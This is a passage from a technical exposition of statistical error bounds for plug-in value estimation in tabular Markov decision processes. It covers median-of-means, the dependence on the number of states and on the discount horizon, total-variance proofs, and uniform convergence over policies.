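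Suppose γ = 0.99, S = 300, n = 10,000, and the jackpot state pays 1 per step. The jackpot state is then worth 100, and the probability q of drawing it from a start state is 1 in 300,000. The 100 start states have a million draws in total, which contain 3.3 jackpots on average and at least one with probability 0.96. If exactly one of a start state's draws is a jackpot, its estimated jackpot probability is 1 in 10,000, thirty times the true probability, and its estimated value is too high by 0.0096.

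The standard deviation of the estimate at any single start state is 0.0018, so this error is more than five standard deviations. The largest of 100 normally distributed errors would typically be less than three standard deviations. The sup-norm error is therefore about γ·span(V)/n, which is larger than the variance term by a factor of order √S. No bound for the plug-in estimator that contains only the variance term can hold for all such processes.

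In this construction, q depends on the amount of data. For a fixed process, the error again falls as the inverse square root of n once n is well above 1/q, which is 300,000 here, because the data then contain many jackpots from every start state.

The span term in the theorem has an additional factor of 1/(1−γ) that is missing from the error in this example. Pananjady and Wainwright conjectured that some other process has an error as large as that term.

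### Median-of-means

The trouble in the example comes from averages, which a single extreme draw can distort. Median-of-means, a standard device in robust statistics, limits that influence. To estimate the average of V over the next state:

1. Split the n samples from the state into K groups of equal size.
2. Average V over the next states in each group.
3. Take the median of the K averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a group average differs from its expected value by more than twice its standard deviation, 2σ(s)√(K/n), with probability at most 1/4. The median of the group averages can be that far off only if about half of them are. We expect at most a quarter to be that far off, and the probability that half or more are is at most exp(−K/8). Pananjady and Wainwright choose K = 8·log(4S/δ), which makes this probability at most δ/(4S) at each state. The bound has no span term because the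 argument uses only the variance, not the range.

V is unknown, so the estimator has to solve the Bellman equation with the median in place of the average. The median is not linear, so a matrix inverse no longer gives the answer. We can instead start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side of the equation, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ.

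For known rewards, Theorem 3 of Pananjady and Wainwright bounds the sup-norm error of this estimator, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

c·γ/(1−γ) × √(L/n) × max over s of σ(s).

In the jackpot example with 20 groups, the median stays at zero unless about half of the groups from the same start state contain a jackpot. With 3.3 jackpots in the whole data set, this almost never happens. The estimator therefore puts the jackpot's contribution to the value of the start state at zero, and its error is the true contribution, 0.00033. The plug-in error is thirty times as large. But median-of-means has the smaller error here because it ignores the rare event, so it would be of little use for estimating how often a power grid fails.

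Pananjady and Wainwright simulated this construction with n = 10,000 and 1,000 trials for each setting. The number of copies grew as 1/(1−γ) to the power 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Median-of-means had a lower error than the plug-in estimator in all three cases. When the power is 1, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises S from 30 to 300. By the arithmetic above, the plug-in error then rises from about 0.001 to about 0.01, while the median-of-means error stays near 0.0003.

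They also compared the estimators on two-state chains like the machine, again with n = 10,000 and with K = 20, where no rare event dominates. Theory predicts that both estimators' errors grow as 1/(1−γ) to the power 1.5, 1 or 0.5, depending on how far apart the rewards of the two states are. The simulated errors agreed well with these predictions.

Median-of-means also has drawbacks. When the group averages are roughly normal, their median has a standard deviation up to 25 percent larger than that of the overall average. Its guarantee is also weaker for long horizons, because Theorem 3 multiplies the largest σ(s) by the full effective horizon instead of adding the standard deviations along the process's path. For rewards in [0,1], this makes the worst-case bound larger than the plug-in estimator's by a factor of order 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. Pananjady and Wainwright believe that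 a sharper analysis would remove this factor, but did not prove it.

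## Where the number of states enters

Published error bounds for the plug-in estimator grow at different rates with the number of states, S. Some scale with √(log S), others with √S, and others with S. All can be correct for the same estimator, because they use different measures of the amount of data or give different guarantees.

### One policy chosen in advance

The Hoeffding bound from the previous section, γ/(1−γ)² × √(log(2S/δ)/(2n)), grows most slowly with S. It requires all S one-step errors to be small at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the S guarantees fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. We can therefore keep the total at most δ by allowing each state a failure probability of δ/S, which turns the log(2/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality into log(2S/δ).

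With S = 100, n = 10,000, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 90 × √(8.29/20,000), or 1.83, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10. Increasing the number of states a hundredfold, to 10,000, with the other values unchanged raises the bound by only 25 percent, to 2.29.

However, n counts samples per state, so the larger problem uses 100 million samples where the smaller one uses one million. There is no way around this in a table, where nothing relates one row of P to another. A transition recorded in one state tells us nothing about the probabilities in the next, and every row needs its own data. If we spread N samples evenly over all state-action pairs, each pair gets N/(S·A) of them, and the error bound is of order √(S·A·log(S/δ)/N)/(1−γ)². (If we sample only the actions of a single deterministic policy, the factor A disappears.)

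Suppose the number of states grows from 100 to 400 and we sample only the policy's own actions. If we keep 10,000 samples per state, the bound rises from 1.83 to 1.98. If we instead keep the total at one million samples, it slightly more than doubles, to 3.96.

### Estimating whole rows

A different argument leaves V out at first and starts with the accuracy of each row of P̂ as a probability distribution. The usual measure is the L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the row's estimated and true probabilities. The largest L1 error over all rows is the ε_P of the simulation lemma.

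The L1 error of a row is of order √(S/n). For example, if a row gives each of S next states probability 1/S, the observed frequency of each next state has a standard deviation of about √(1/(S·n)), and its average absolute error is about 80 percent of that. The S errors add up to about 0.8·√(S/n), which is 0.08 for S = 100 and n = 10,000.

For a guarantee, we can use the fact that the L1 error is twice the largest amount by which P̂ overstates the probability of any set of next states. (The set with the largest overstatement contains exactly the states that the sample overcounts.) The derivation then goes as follows:

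1. For one set chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that P̂ overstates its probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2).
2. There are 2^S − 2 sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states, whose probabilities P̂ always gets right.
3. By the union bound, the L1 error is at least ε with probability at most (2^S − 2)·exp(−nε²/2).

This inequality is due to Weissman and colleagues. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) restates it in a slightly stronger form, whose exponent is larger for lopsided distributions. For example, if one next state has probability 0.9, the exponent is 0.69nε² instead of 0.5nε², which lowers the guaranteed L1 error by about 15 percent. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) derives L1 bounds through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions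 are. Such refinements can improve the constant but not the order √(S/n), because the typical error of a uniform row is already that large.

The number of states now sits outside the logarithm because the logarithm of 2^S is 0.69·S. Requiring the inequality for all S rows at once gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_P ≤ √( 2·(0.69·S + log(S/δ)) / n ).

In the example with 100 states, the bound on ε_P is 0.124, not far above the typical value of 0.08. Multiplying it by the simulation lemma's factor of γ/(2(1−γ)²) = 45 gives a bound of 5.58 on the value error. This is about three times the 1.83 from the fixed-vector argument, for the same estimator and data.

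The factors γ, 1−γ and n cancel when we divide one bound by the other, which leaves

√( (0.69·S + log(S/δ)) / log(2S/δ) ).

Apart from the logarithm, this ratio grows as √S. At 1,000 states, the whole-row bound is 16.9 and the fixed-vector bound is 2.07. At 10,000 states, they are 53.0 and 2.29, and the ratio has risen from the earlier 3.0 to 23. Both of these whole-row bounds are worthless because the scale only runs from 0 to 10.

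### Why values can be accurate when the model is not

Most of this gap arises in the step from rows to values. The simulation lemma must hold for the worst value function compatible with a given L1 error, which is high at exactly the next states that the sample overcounted and low at the rest.

Suppose again that a row is uniform over 100 next states and n = 10,000, and that half of the next states have value 10 and half have value 0. The one-step error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the overcounted states were exactly those with value 10, the one-step error would be 10 times half the L1 error, or about 0.4, which is eight times as large. But the true value function doesn't depend on the sample, so the overcounts and undercounts among the states with value 10 mostly cancel. With more next states, there are more errors to cancel, and the ratio of the worst-case error to the standard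 deviation grows as √S.

Chen and colleagues point out that when the horizon and ε are constant, on the order of S samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the values. Learning P, which has about S² free entries, can take S times as many.

With 10,000 states, uniform transition probabilities and n = 10,000, about 37 percent of the entries in each row of P̂ are zero, although every true probability is positive. The L1 error of a row is about 0.74, but the fixed-vector bound of 2.29 still holds.

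### All policies at once

The fixed-vector argument works for any policy chosen before seeing the data. It also works for K such policies at once if the union bound covers all of them, which changes log(2S/δ) to log(2SK/δ). In the example with 100 states, covering a million policies raises the error bound from 1.83 to 2.99.

But there are A^S deterministic policies, since each of the S states allows A choices. With two actions and 100 states, that is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. This adds 69 to the logarithm and raises the bound to 5.6, the same as the whole-row bound with two actions. The two agree because a set of next states and a two-action policy are each a list of S yes-or-no choices, so both union bounds count 2^S lists.

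The union bound over policies loosens as the number of actions grows, because its logarithm contains S·log A, while the whole-row bound hardly changes. The whole-row bound doesn't depend on the policy, so once all rows are accurate, the values of all policies are accurate too, including the infinitely many randomised ones. Jamieson attributes the extra factor of S in the amount of data to covering all policies at once.

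The table compares these analyses for rewards in [0,1] and n samples of each state-action pair, so that N = S·A·n. It omits constants and log(1/δ), and also log S wherever a power of S dominates it. Every row uses the cruder horizon factor 1/(1−γ)² so that the dependence on S is easy to compare.

| Guarantee | Error with n samples per pair | Error with N samples in total | Total samples for error ε |
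|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy, using V | √(log S / n) / (1−γ)² | √(S·A·log S / N) / (1−γ)² | S·A·log S / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| All policies, through whole rows | √(S / n) / (1−γ)² | S·√(A / N) / (1−γ)² | S²·A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| All deterministic policies, through a union bound | √(S·log A / n) / (1−γ)² | S·√(A·log A / N) / (1−γ)² | S²·A·log A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |

For a fixed total number of samples N, the error of the plug-in estimate of one fixed policy grows as √S, up to a logarithm. With a fixed number of samples per state-action pair, the bound grows only as √(log S). Determining whether that logarithm is necessary would require a lower bound. An error bound proportional to S at fixed N comes from a guarantee for all policies and is loose for a single policy.

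A good policy can also be learned without accurate value estimates for every policy. Jamieson shows that the error in the estimated best value lies between two expressions, each an inverse matrix times (P − P̂)V*, where V* is the value function of the truly best policy. Because V* does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. Estimating the best achievable value then takes on the order of S·A samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, instead of S²·A.

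### Rates for different classes of policies

Accuracy over all policies in some class is called uniform convergence, a standard notion in statistical learning theory. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) studied it for the plug-in estimator in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. One motivation is that a uniform bound also covers policies derived from the same data.

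Their process runs for H steps without discounting, and its transition probabilities may change from step to step. The data are complete episodes from a behaviour policy. The rates contain d_m, the smallest nonzero probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at any step. If it visits all pairs equally often, 1/d_m equals S·A, which already includes a factor of S because, as before, every row needs its own data.

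The next table gives the number of episodes, each with H transitions, that is enough to guarantee an error of at most ε for rewards in [0,1]. It omits logarithmic factors and terms that matter only for small samples.

| Policies covered | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | H² / (d_m·ε²) |
| Policies close to the best one in the estimated model | H³ / (d_m·ε²) |
| All deterministic policies | H³·S / (d_m·ε²) |
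| All policies, including randomised ones | H⁴·S / (d_m·ε²) |
| All policies, by the simulation lemma alone | H⁴·S² / (d_m·ε²) |

The rate for deterministic policies follows from the rate for one policy by a union bound. A policy may choose differently at each step, so there are A^(H·S) deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is H·S·log A. Multiplying the H² in the rate for one policy by H·S gives H³·S. A union bound fails for randomised policies because there are infinitely many. Yin and colleagues instead bound the expected value of the largest error over all policies, then show that the largest error is rarely far from that value. The resulting bound has another factor of H.

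The S² in the last row of the table comes from a loose bound on the L1 error. The bound allows each of the S transition probabilities in a row an error of order 1/√n and adds these errors to get S/√n, although most of the probabilities are far too small to have errors of that size. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues note that a standard refinement lowers the simulation lemma's rate to H⁴·S, which equals their own rate for the class of all policies. For this largest class, their new argument therefore gives no better order than the refined lemma. It still gives better rates for the smaller classes, by a factor of H²·S for one fixed policy. Yin and colleagues conclude that, because of the lemma, people wrongly believed that the plug-in estimator needed too much data.

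They also remark that the explicit factor of S disappears from the bound for all policies when δ is below e^(−S). But the bound is no smaller, because log(1/δ) is then larger than S. For 100 states, e^(−S) is about 4 × 10^(−44), a level of confidence that no application needs. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) also obtains improved bounds for small δ, in its case for certainty equivalence, another name for the plug-in approach to policy learning.

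The error bound for policies close to the estimated best one has no extra factor of S, even though this class of policies depends on the data. A policy belongs to the class if its estimated value is within √H/S of the estimated best value at every state and every step. Since all these policies have nearly the same estimated value function, the proof can use one reference vector and a small correction instead of a union bound over exponentially many vectors. The correction is at most the L1 error of a row times the distance between value functions. With an L1 error of order √(S/n) and a distance of at most √H/S, the correction is of order √(H/(S·n)), which doesn't grow with S.

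The class is narrow, though. For H = 100 and S = 100, it contains only policies whose estimated values are within 0.1 of the best, on a scale of 0 to 100. It includes the policy from a planning algorithm that stops slightly early, but would usually exclude a cautious policy that gives up some estimated reward for safety.

Yin and colleagues also ran a simulation with two states and two actions. One action leaves the state unchanged, and the other moves to a random state with probabilities that change over time. For each horizon H they generated 2,048 episodes and repeated this 100 times. There were too many policies to compute the largest error over all of them, so they measured how far the policy that is best in the estimated model falls short of the truly best one. This shortfall is at most twice the largest error. The error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H, and the shortfall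 in proportion to H^1.5. These rates match the predicted square roots of H² and H³. The simulation always had two states, so it tested how the error depends on H but not how it depends on S.

### Is the extra factor of S real?

Yin, Bai and Wang proved that no estimator can be accurate for all deterministic policies with fewer than order H³/(d_m·ε²) episodes, but their upper bound is S times larger. The earlier *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) left a similar gap. It guarantees accuracy for all deterministic policies with an estimator that splits the data into parts, but the resulting rate for learning a policy is S times the lower bound for that task.

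Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, settled the question for model-based methods. For H-step processes whose transition probabilities stay the same over time, accuracy for all deterministic policies takes at least order H²·S/(d_m·ε²) episodes. (Their d_m averages the visit probabilities over the H steps.) The core of the proof is an argument about two steps:

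1. The process moves from a state s to one of S next states. Each next state offers one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.
2. A policy therefore decides which next states pay. Its value at s is the total probability of those states.
3. Consider the policy that collects the reward at exactly the states that P̂ overcounts. Its estimated value is too high by half the L1 error of the row.

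Some policy always has an error of order √(S/n). For a uniform row with 100 next states and n = 10,000, that error is about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the error for a policy fixed in advance has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The simulation lemma allows for an unfavourable value function, and the worst policy actually has one. This is why the whole-row bound is loose for a single policy fixed in advance but has the right dependence on S when it must hold for all policies at once.

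A different estimator of P would not help, because √(S/n) is also the minimax rate for estimating a distribution in L1 error. The theorem does not apply to methods that estimate each policy's value without a common model.

Covering many reward functions affects the amount of data needed in much the same way as covering many policies. Yin and Wang consider learning a good policy for each of K reward functions from the same recorded transitions. If the K functions are chosen before looking at the data, the number of episodes needed is of order H²·log(K)/(d_m·ε²), so a long list requires little more data than a short one. If the guarantee has to cover every possible reward function, including ones designed after looking at the data, the number of states S replaces log(K), and the number of episodes needed is of order H²·S/(d_m·ε²).

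### When the number of possible next states replaces S

In many processes, only a few next states are possible from each state. For example, a machine part wears by one grade or stays as it is, and a robot on a grid moves to a neighbouring cell. A next state with probability zero never appears in the sample, so its estimated probability is also zero and it adds nothing to the L1 error. If each row has at most B possible next states, we can replace 2^S − 2 by 2^B − 2 in Weissman's inequality, and the L1 error is of order √(B/n), up to the logarithm for covering all rows. The analyst has to know B but not which next states are possible.

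With 10,000 states, B = 5, and n, γ and δ as before, the whole-row bound falls from 53.0 to 2.51. The fixed-vector bound is 2.29, so when transitions are this sparse, the error bound for all policies is only slightly larger than the bound for one.

A row with many possible next states can also be estimated about as accurately as a short one if most of the probability is on a few of them. The observed frequency of a next state with probability p has an average absolute error of at most √(p/n). Summed over all next states, this gives an average L1 error of at most √(E/n), where E is the square of the sum of √p. For a uniform row, E equals S. If one next state has probability 0.99 and 99 others share the rest equally, E is about 4. E can be finite even when infinitely many next states are possible. For example, it is about 5.8 for probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. *On the Convergence of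 the Empirical Distribution* (2012) develops guarantees for such infinite cases, where bounds based on the number of outcomes don't apply.

Neither B nor E changes the number of rows. With at most B possible next states per row, accuracy for all policies takes a total number of samples proportional to S·A·B instead of S²·A, up to logarithms. The factor of S remains because every state still needs its own data. It shrinks only if the policy can't reach some states from the starting states of interest. The rows for those unreachable states don't affect the starting states' values, so the analyst can leave them out.

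## How the discount horizon enters

With n samples per state, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) affects the error far more than the number of states does. The bounds derived so far grow with the square of the effective horizon, but the worst-case error grows only with its 3/2 power. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the worst-case error by about 32, while the bounds grow by a factor of 100.

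### Why the direct argument is too pessimistic

The direct argument uses the worst case for both the number of discounted steps, 1/(1−γ), and the standard deviation σ(s) of the next state's value, which is taken to be half the range of values at every step. For γ = 0.99, this gives 100 steps with a standard deviation of 50, so each step contributes an error of 50/√n and the total is 5,000/√n.

No process can have such a large σ at every step. For σ(s) to equal 50, the next state must be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. But a state is worth 100 only if the policy is certain to earn 1 at every step from then on, and 0 only if it is certain to earn nothing, so no uncertainty remains after that step. A process can have uncertainty at many steps only if σ is small at most of them.

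### The total variance along a path

To make this precise, consider a single run of the policy from state s₀, and let G be the discounted sum of rewards that it happens to earn. The mean of G is V(s₀). The Bellman equation lets us write the difference as a sum of surprises, one per step:

G − V(s₀) = γ[V(s₁) − (PV)(s₀)] + γ²[V(s₂) − (PV)(s₁)] + …

Each bracket is the value of the state the process reached, minus the average value of the states it could have reached. This difference is zero on average, whatever happened earlier. The brackets are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

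variance of G = expected value of γ²σ²(s₀) + γ⁴σ²(s₁) + γ⁶σ²(s₂) + …

Since G lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), its variance is at most 1/(4(1−γ)²). So the discounted sum of the one-step variances along the path cannot exceed the squared scale of V, even though the sum has many terms.

The error formula discounts step t by γ^t, while this sum uses γ^(2t), so we need a slightly different version. Chen and colleagues derive it from the Bellman equation. Squares and products of vectors here are taken entry by entry, and V_max is the largest entry of V.

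1. By definition, σ² = PV² − (PV)².
2. The Bellman equation gives PV = (V − r)/γ. Substituting this, expanding the square and dropping the term −r²/γ² gives σ² ≤ PV² − V²/γ² + 2rV/γ².
3. Since γ² ≤ γ, the first two terms are together at most −(I − γP)V²/γ².
4. Multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ turns those two terms into −V²/γ², which is never positive. In the last term, we can replace V by V_max and use (I − γP)⁻¹r = V.

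The result is

(I − γP)⁻¹σ² ≤ 2V_max²/γ² ≤ 2/(γ²(1−γ)²).

(Keeping the −V² from step 4 would halve the bound.) Multiplying the largest possible variance by the number of steps would instead give 1/(4(1−γ)³), which has an extra factor of the horizon. Zurek and Chen trace this total-variance technique to Sobel (1982) and to Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013).

### From variances to standard deviations

The error bound must add standard deviations rather than variances, because a process that returns to a state uses the same wrong probabilities again, and the repeated errors don't cancel.

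Jensen's inequality connects the two sums. It implies that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Each row of (1−γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ is nonnegative and sums to 1, so multiplying by this matrix takes averages. Hence

(I − γP)⁻¹σ ≤ √( (I − γP)⁻¹σ² / (1−γ) ) ≤ √2 / (γ(1−γ)^(3/2)).

A rough calculation that ignores constants gives the power 3/2. For γ = 0.99, the total variance is at most of order 100² = 10,000. If this maximum is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviations then add up to 1,000, which is 100^(3/2).

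Pananjady and Wainwright obtain their worst-case rate by inserting such a bound, taken from Azar and colleagues, into their theorem for individual processes. The derivation above relied on V satisfying the Bellman equation for the same P that appears in the inverse. The exact error formula, however, pairs the true V with the inverse for the estimated model, (I − γP̂)⁻¹. For very large n, the inverses for P̂ and P are nearly equal and this doesn't matter, but a proof for all n must account for the difference.

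### A complete proof for a fixed policy

Lemmas 6.2, 6.3 and 7.1 of Zurek and Chen are enough to prove the rate for a deterministic policy chosen in advance. The lemmas allow an approximate value function, which Zurek and Chen need for policy learning. For evaluation we can use the true value function V, which shortens the argument. We assume that rewards lie in [0,1], γ is positive, and n is at least 6.

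Let e = (P̂ − P)V be the vector of one-step errors, and let σ̂² be the vector of variances of V under the rows of P̂. Let X, the total variance in the estimated model, be the largest entry of (I − γP̂)⁻¹σ̂². Let ℓ = 3·log(4S/δ) and y = √(ℓ/((1−γ)n)).

1. **One-step errors (Lemma 7.1).** A version of Bernstein's inequality uses the variance in the sample instead of the true one. With a union bound over states, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that |e| ≤ σ̂·√(ℓ/n) + ℓ/((1−γ)n) at every state. Everything after this step is algebra.
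2. **Accumulation (Lemma 6.2).** Jensen's inequality, applied in the estimated model, gives (I − γP̂)⁻¹|e| ≤ y√X + y²/(1−γ). By the exact error formula, |V̂ − V| is at most γ times this.
3. **Total variance (Lemma 6.3).** The average of V under the estimated model is P̂V = PV + e = (V − r)/γ + e. Expanding the variance as before now leaves an extra term: σ̂² ≤ P̂V² − V²/γ² + 2rV/γ² + 2V|e|/γ. After multiplication by (I − γP̂)⁻¹, the first two terms are again never positive. Since r ≤ 1 and V ≤ 1/(1−γ), X is at most 2/(γ²(1−γ)²) plus 2/(γ(1−γ)) times the largest entry of (I − γP̂)⁻¹|e|.
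4. **Solving for X.** Step 2 bounds that largest entry by an expression containing √X, so X appears on both sides. The inequality has the form X ≤ a√X + b, which implies X ≤ a² + 2b. Here this gives X ≤ (4 + 8y²)/(γ²(1−γ)²).
5. **The error.** Inserting this into step 2 gives |V̂ − V| ≤ (2y + 4y²)/(1−γ) at every state.

If y is at most 1/4, the bound in step 5 is at most 3y/(1−γ). If y is larger, 4y/(1−γ) exceeds 1/(1−γ), and no error can be that large because V and V̂ both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). In either case the error is at most 4y/(1−γ), and therefore

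max over s of |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ 7·√( log(4S/δ) / ((1−γ)³ n) ).

For n below 6, y always exceeds 1/4, so the final bound holds for every n. Its constant is 7, compared with 37 in Zurek and Chen's theorem, which must also hold for policies learned from the data.

The next table compares step 5 with the direct bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, for S = 100, δ = 0.05 and a million samples per state.

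| γ | Largest possible value | Direct bound | Bound from step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,034 | 436 |

The direct bound is smaller at γ = 0.9 because it has better constants. At γ = 0.999, it rules out none of the range, while the other bound still rules out more than half.

Zurek and Chen's lemmas contain the span of V where this proof uses 1/(1−γ), which makes the leading term of the error 2√(ℓ·span(V)/n)/(1−γ). If γ = 0.99 and the highest and lowest state values differ by 4, this is a fifth of the leading term above. When the span stays bounded as γ approaches 1, the error grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

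### The recursive proof

Chen and colleagues present a different proof, which Li and colleagues developed in 2020. The proof requires comparing (I − γP̂)⁻¹σ with (I − γP)⁻¹σ. The entries of σ are nonnegative, so we can treat σ as a new reward vector. The two expressions are then the policy's values under this reward in the estimated and true models, and their difference is another evaluation error.

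The same argument bounds this second error in terms of the error in a third value function, whose rewards are the standard deviations of the second value function, and so on. Each level multiplies the remaining error by γ√(β/n), where β is a logarithm times an unspecified constant. The auxiliary values grow by a factor of at most √2/(γ√(1−γ)) per level. When n is at least 64β/(1−γ), the product of these two factors is below 1/2, so the contributions shrink geometrically. After about log(1/(1−γ)) + 1 levels (six for γ = 0.99), a crude bound on the remaining error is enough.

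This condition on n is not restrictive in practice, because when n is of order β/(1−γ), the error bound is already of order 1/(1−γ), the full range of values. Pananjady and Wainwright's condition grows as 1/(1−γ)², so at γ = 0.999 it requires n to be a thousand times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zurek and Chen's argument requires only n ≥ 6 and applies Bernstein's inequality to the single vector V. The recursive proof must apply it to the value function at every level, which adds a small dependence on the horizon to the logarithm.

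### A chain whose error grows as the power 3/2

The error for the machine from the earlier sections can grow at the 3/2 rate, but not if its survival probability stays fixed at p = 0.9. The machine is then worth at most 10 for any γ. The standard deviation of its estimated value is 7.5/√n at γ = 0.9 and 25/√n at γ = 0.99, and it never exceeds 30/√n.

The error keeps growing with the horizon only if the machine also lasts longer. Pananjady and Wainwright use p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), so the machine works for 3γ/(1−γ) steps on average, about three times the effective horizon. Then 1 − γp = (4/3)(1−γ), and a working machine has value 0.75/(1−γ).

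| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability p | 0.9630 | 0.9966 |
| Value of a working machine | 7.5 | 75 |
| Standard deviation σ of the next state's value | 1.42 | 4.34 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated value | 9.6/√n | 323/√n |

The last row gives the first-order approximation, γ·V(1)·σ/√n. It grows by a factor of 33.7, close to the predicted 10^1.5 = 31.6, and by a factor of 31.8 from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999.

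This choice of p comes close to maximising the error for a given γ. Little value is at stake if the machine breaks much sooner, and little is uncertain if it lasts much longer, because it will then almost certainly survive the whole horizon. At the chosen p, the uncertainty is spread across the horizon, and every working step uses the same estimated probability. Jensen's inequality is then close to tight. At γ = 0.99, the sum of standard deviations is 87 percent of the bound that the inequality gives in terms of the summed variances.

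### The simulated slopes

The earlier comparison of the plug-in estimator with median-of-means on two-state chains also tested these exponents. Pananjady and Wainwright varied the reward of the second state. The reward for a working machine is still 1, but the reward for a broken one is 1 − (1−γ)^α, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the reward for a broken machine is 0, as before. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.99, so a breakdown hardly lowers the reward.

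The two rewards differ by (1−γ)^α, and the error in value is proportional to this difference. The error should therefore grow as (1/(1−γ))^(1.5−α). At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is 323/√n for α = 0, 32/√n for α = 0.5 and 3.2/√n for α = 1, although the transition probabilities and the largest reward are the same in all three cases.

When the error was averaged over 1,000 trials for each γ and plotted against 1/(1−γ) on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines with about the predicted slopes. The prediction for the plug-in estimator assumes that n is at least of order 1/(1−γ), because otherwise the span term in the bound can dominate.

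Because p̂ is the only random quantity in this chain, the experiment mostly checks that the first-order approximation is accurate at n = 10,000. It also shows how much the exponent can vary between processes with the same horizon.

### When the error grows only in proportion to the horizon

Pananjady and Wainwright open their paper with a three-state process whose error grows only as 1/(1−γ). Older bounds, based on the fact that the Bellman operator shrinks errors by a factor of γ per step, grow as 1/(1−γ)² for this process, and the worst-case bound grows as 1/(1−γ)^(3/2). At γ = 0.99, Pananjady and Wainwright's bound for individual processes improves on the older bounds by a factor of 100 and on the worst-case bound by a factor of 10. The number of samples needed to guarantee a given error falls by factors of 10,000 and 100, respectively.

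For example, suppose a process has three states. The start state leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to one that gives no reward forever. The next state's value has the largest possible standard deviation, which is 50 at γ = 0.99. But the process leaves the start state after one step and never returns, so the error occurs only once. The standard deviation of the estimated value is 49.5/√n, compared with 4.5/√n at γ = 0.9.

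More generally, suppose the process never returns to a state whose next step is random. Sampling errors at different states are independent and partly cancel. To first order, the standard deviation of V̂(s) is then at most the standard deviation of G divided by √n. This bound is at most 1/(2(1−γ)√n), which is also the guarantee for averaging the rewards of n complete simulated runs.

If the process keeps returning to one state, a single run uses about 1/(1−γ) samples from that state, so n samples amount to roughly n(1−γ) runs. The total reward of a run has a standard deviation of order 1/(1−γ). Dividing this by √(n(1−γ)) gives an error of order 1/((1−γ)^(3/2)√n). The extra half power of 1/(1−γ) arises because longer runs use more samples from the same state.

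### Scaling the rewards and counting episodes

A longer horizon increases the error partly because it allows larger values. If each reward is at most 1−γ, the total discounted reward is at most 1, and the sup-norm error is of order √(log(S/δ)/((1−γ)n)).

The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) depends on how we count the data. K runs, each as long as the effective horizon, contain N = K/(1−γ) transitions, so the factor cancels when we count runs instead of transitions.

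The next table shows how much data is enough to evaluate one fixed policy with error at most ε when all state-action pairs occur equally often. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Unit of data | Each reward at most 1 | Total reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per state-action pair, n | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/((1−γ)ε²) |
| Transitions in total, N | S·A/((1−γ)³ε²) | S·A/((1−γ)ε²) |
| Runs of length 1/(1−γ), K | S·A/((1−γ)²ε²) | S·A/ε² |

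The chain with p = (4γ−1)/(3γ) illustrates the cancellation. The standard deviation of its value estimate, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is 0.96/√n at γ = 0.9 and 3.2/√n at γ = 0.99. In terms of K = n(1−γ), the number of runs' worth of samples, these become 0.30/√K and 0.32/√K.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) proved such a result in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* for recorded episodes of H steps without discounting. They assume that the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1 under any policy, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. A single reward can be as large as 1, so the assumption covers a game whose only reward is 1 for a win at the end.

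Let d_m be the smallest share of the recorded transitions that any state-action pair receives. Once K is at least of order 1/d_m, up to logarithms, the plug-in estimator's error is with high probability at most of order

√( 1 / (K·d_m) ),

again up to logarithms, which include log H. This is the error in the average value over starting states rather than the sup-norm error. Ren and colleagues also proved that no estimator can improve on the order 1/√(K·d_m) in the worst case. They conclude that evaluation under these assumptions is no harder than in a bandit problem, where each episode consists of a single decision.

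The minimum on K is unavoidable because, with far fewer episodes, the data may not include a state-action pair that matters. Ren and colleagues' bound does not have the additional term proportional to √(S·A)/(K·d_m) that appeared in earlier bounds for episodic data and matters when K is small.

However, the error is "nearly horizon-free" only when the number of episodes K is held fixed. In terms of the total number of transitions, N = K·H, the error is of order √(H/(N·d_m)), so if recording each step costs money, longer episodes still make it more expensive to reach the same accuracy.

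The proof by Ren and colleagues has the same mismatch as in the discounted case, since it sums the variances of the true V over visits in the estimated model. They bound this sum by a constant plus an error term for V². The variance of V² then leads to an error term for V⁴, then V⁸, and so on. All these powers stay between 0 and 1 because V does.

At the last level, the proof can use the crude bound H, since each of the H steps contributes an error of at most 1. The proof then takes a square root at each level on the way back up to V, so H soon has little influence. For H = 1,000, four square roots reduce it to 1.54.

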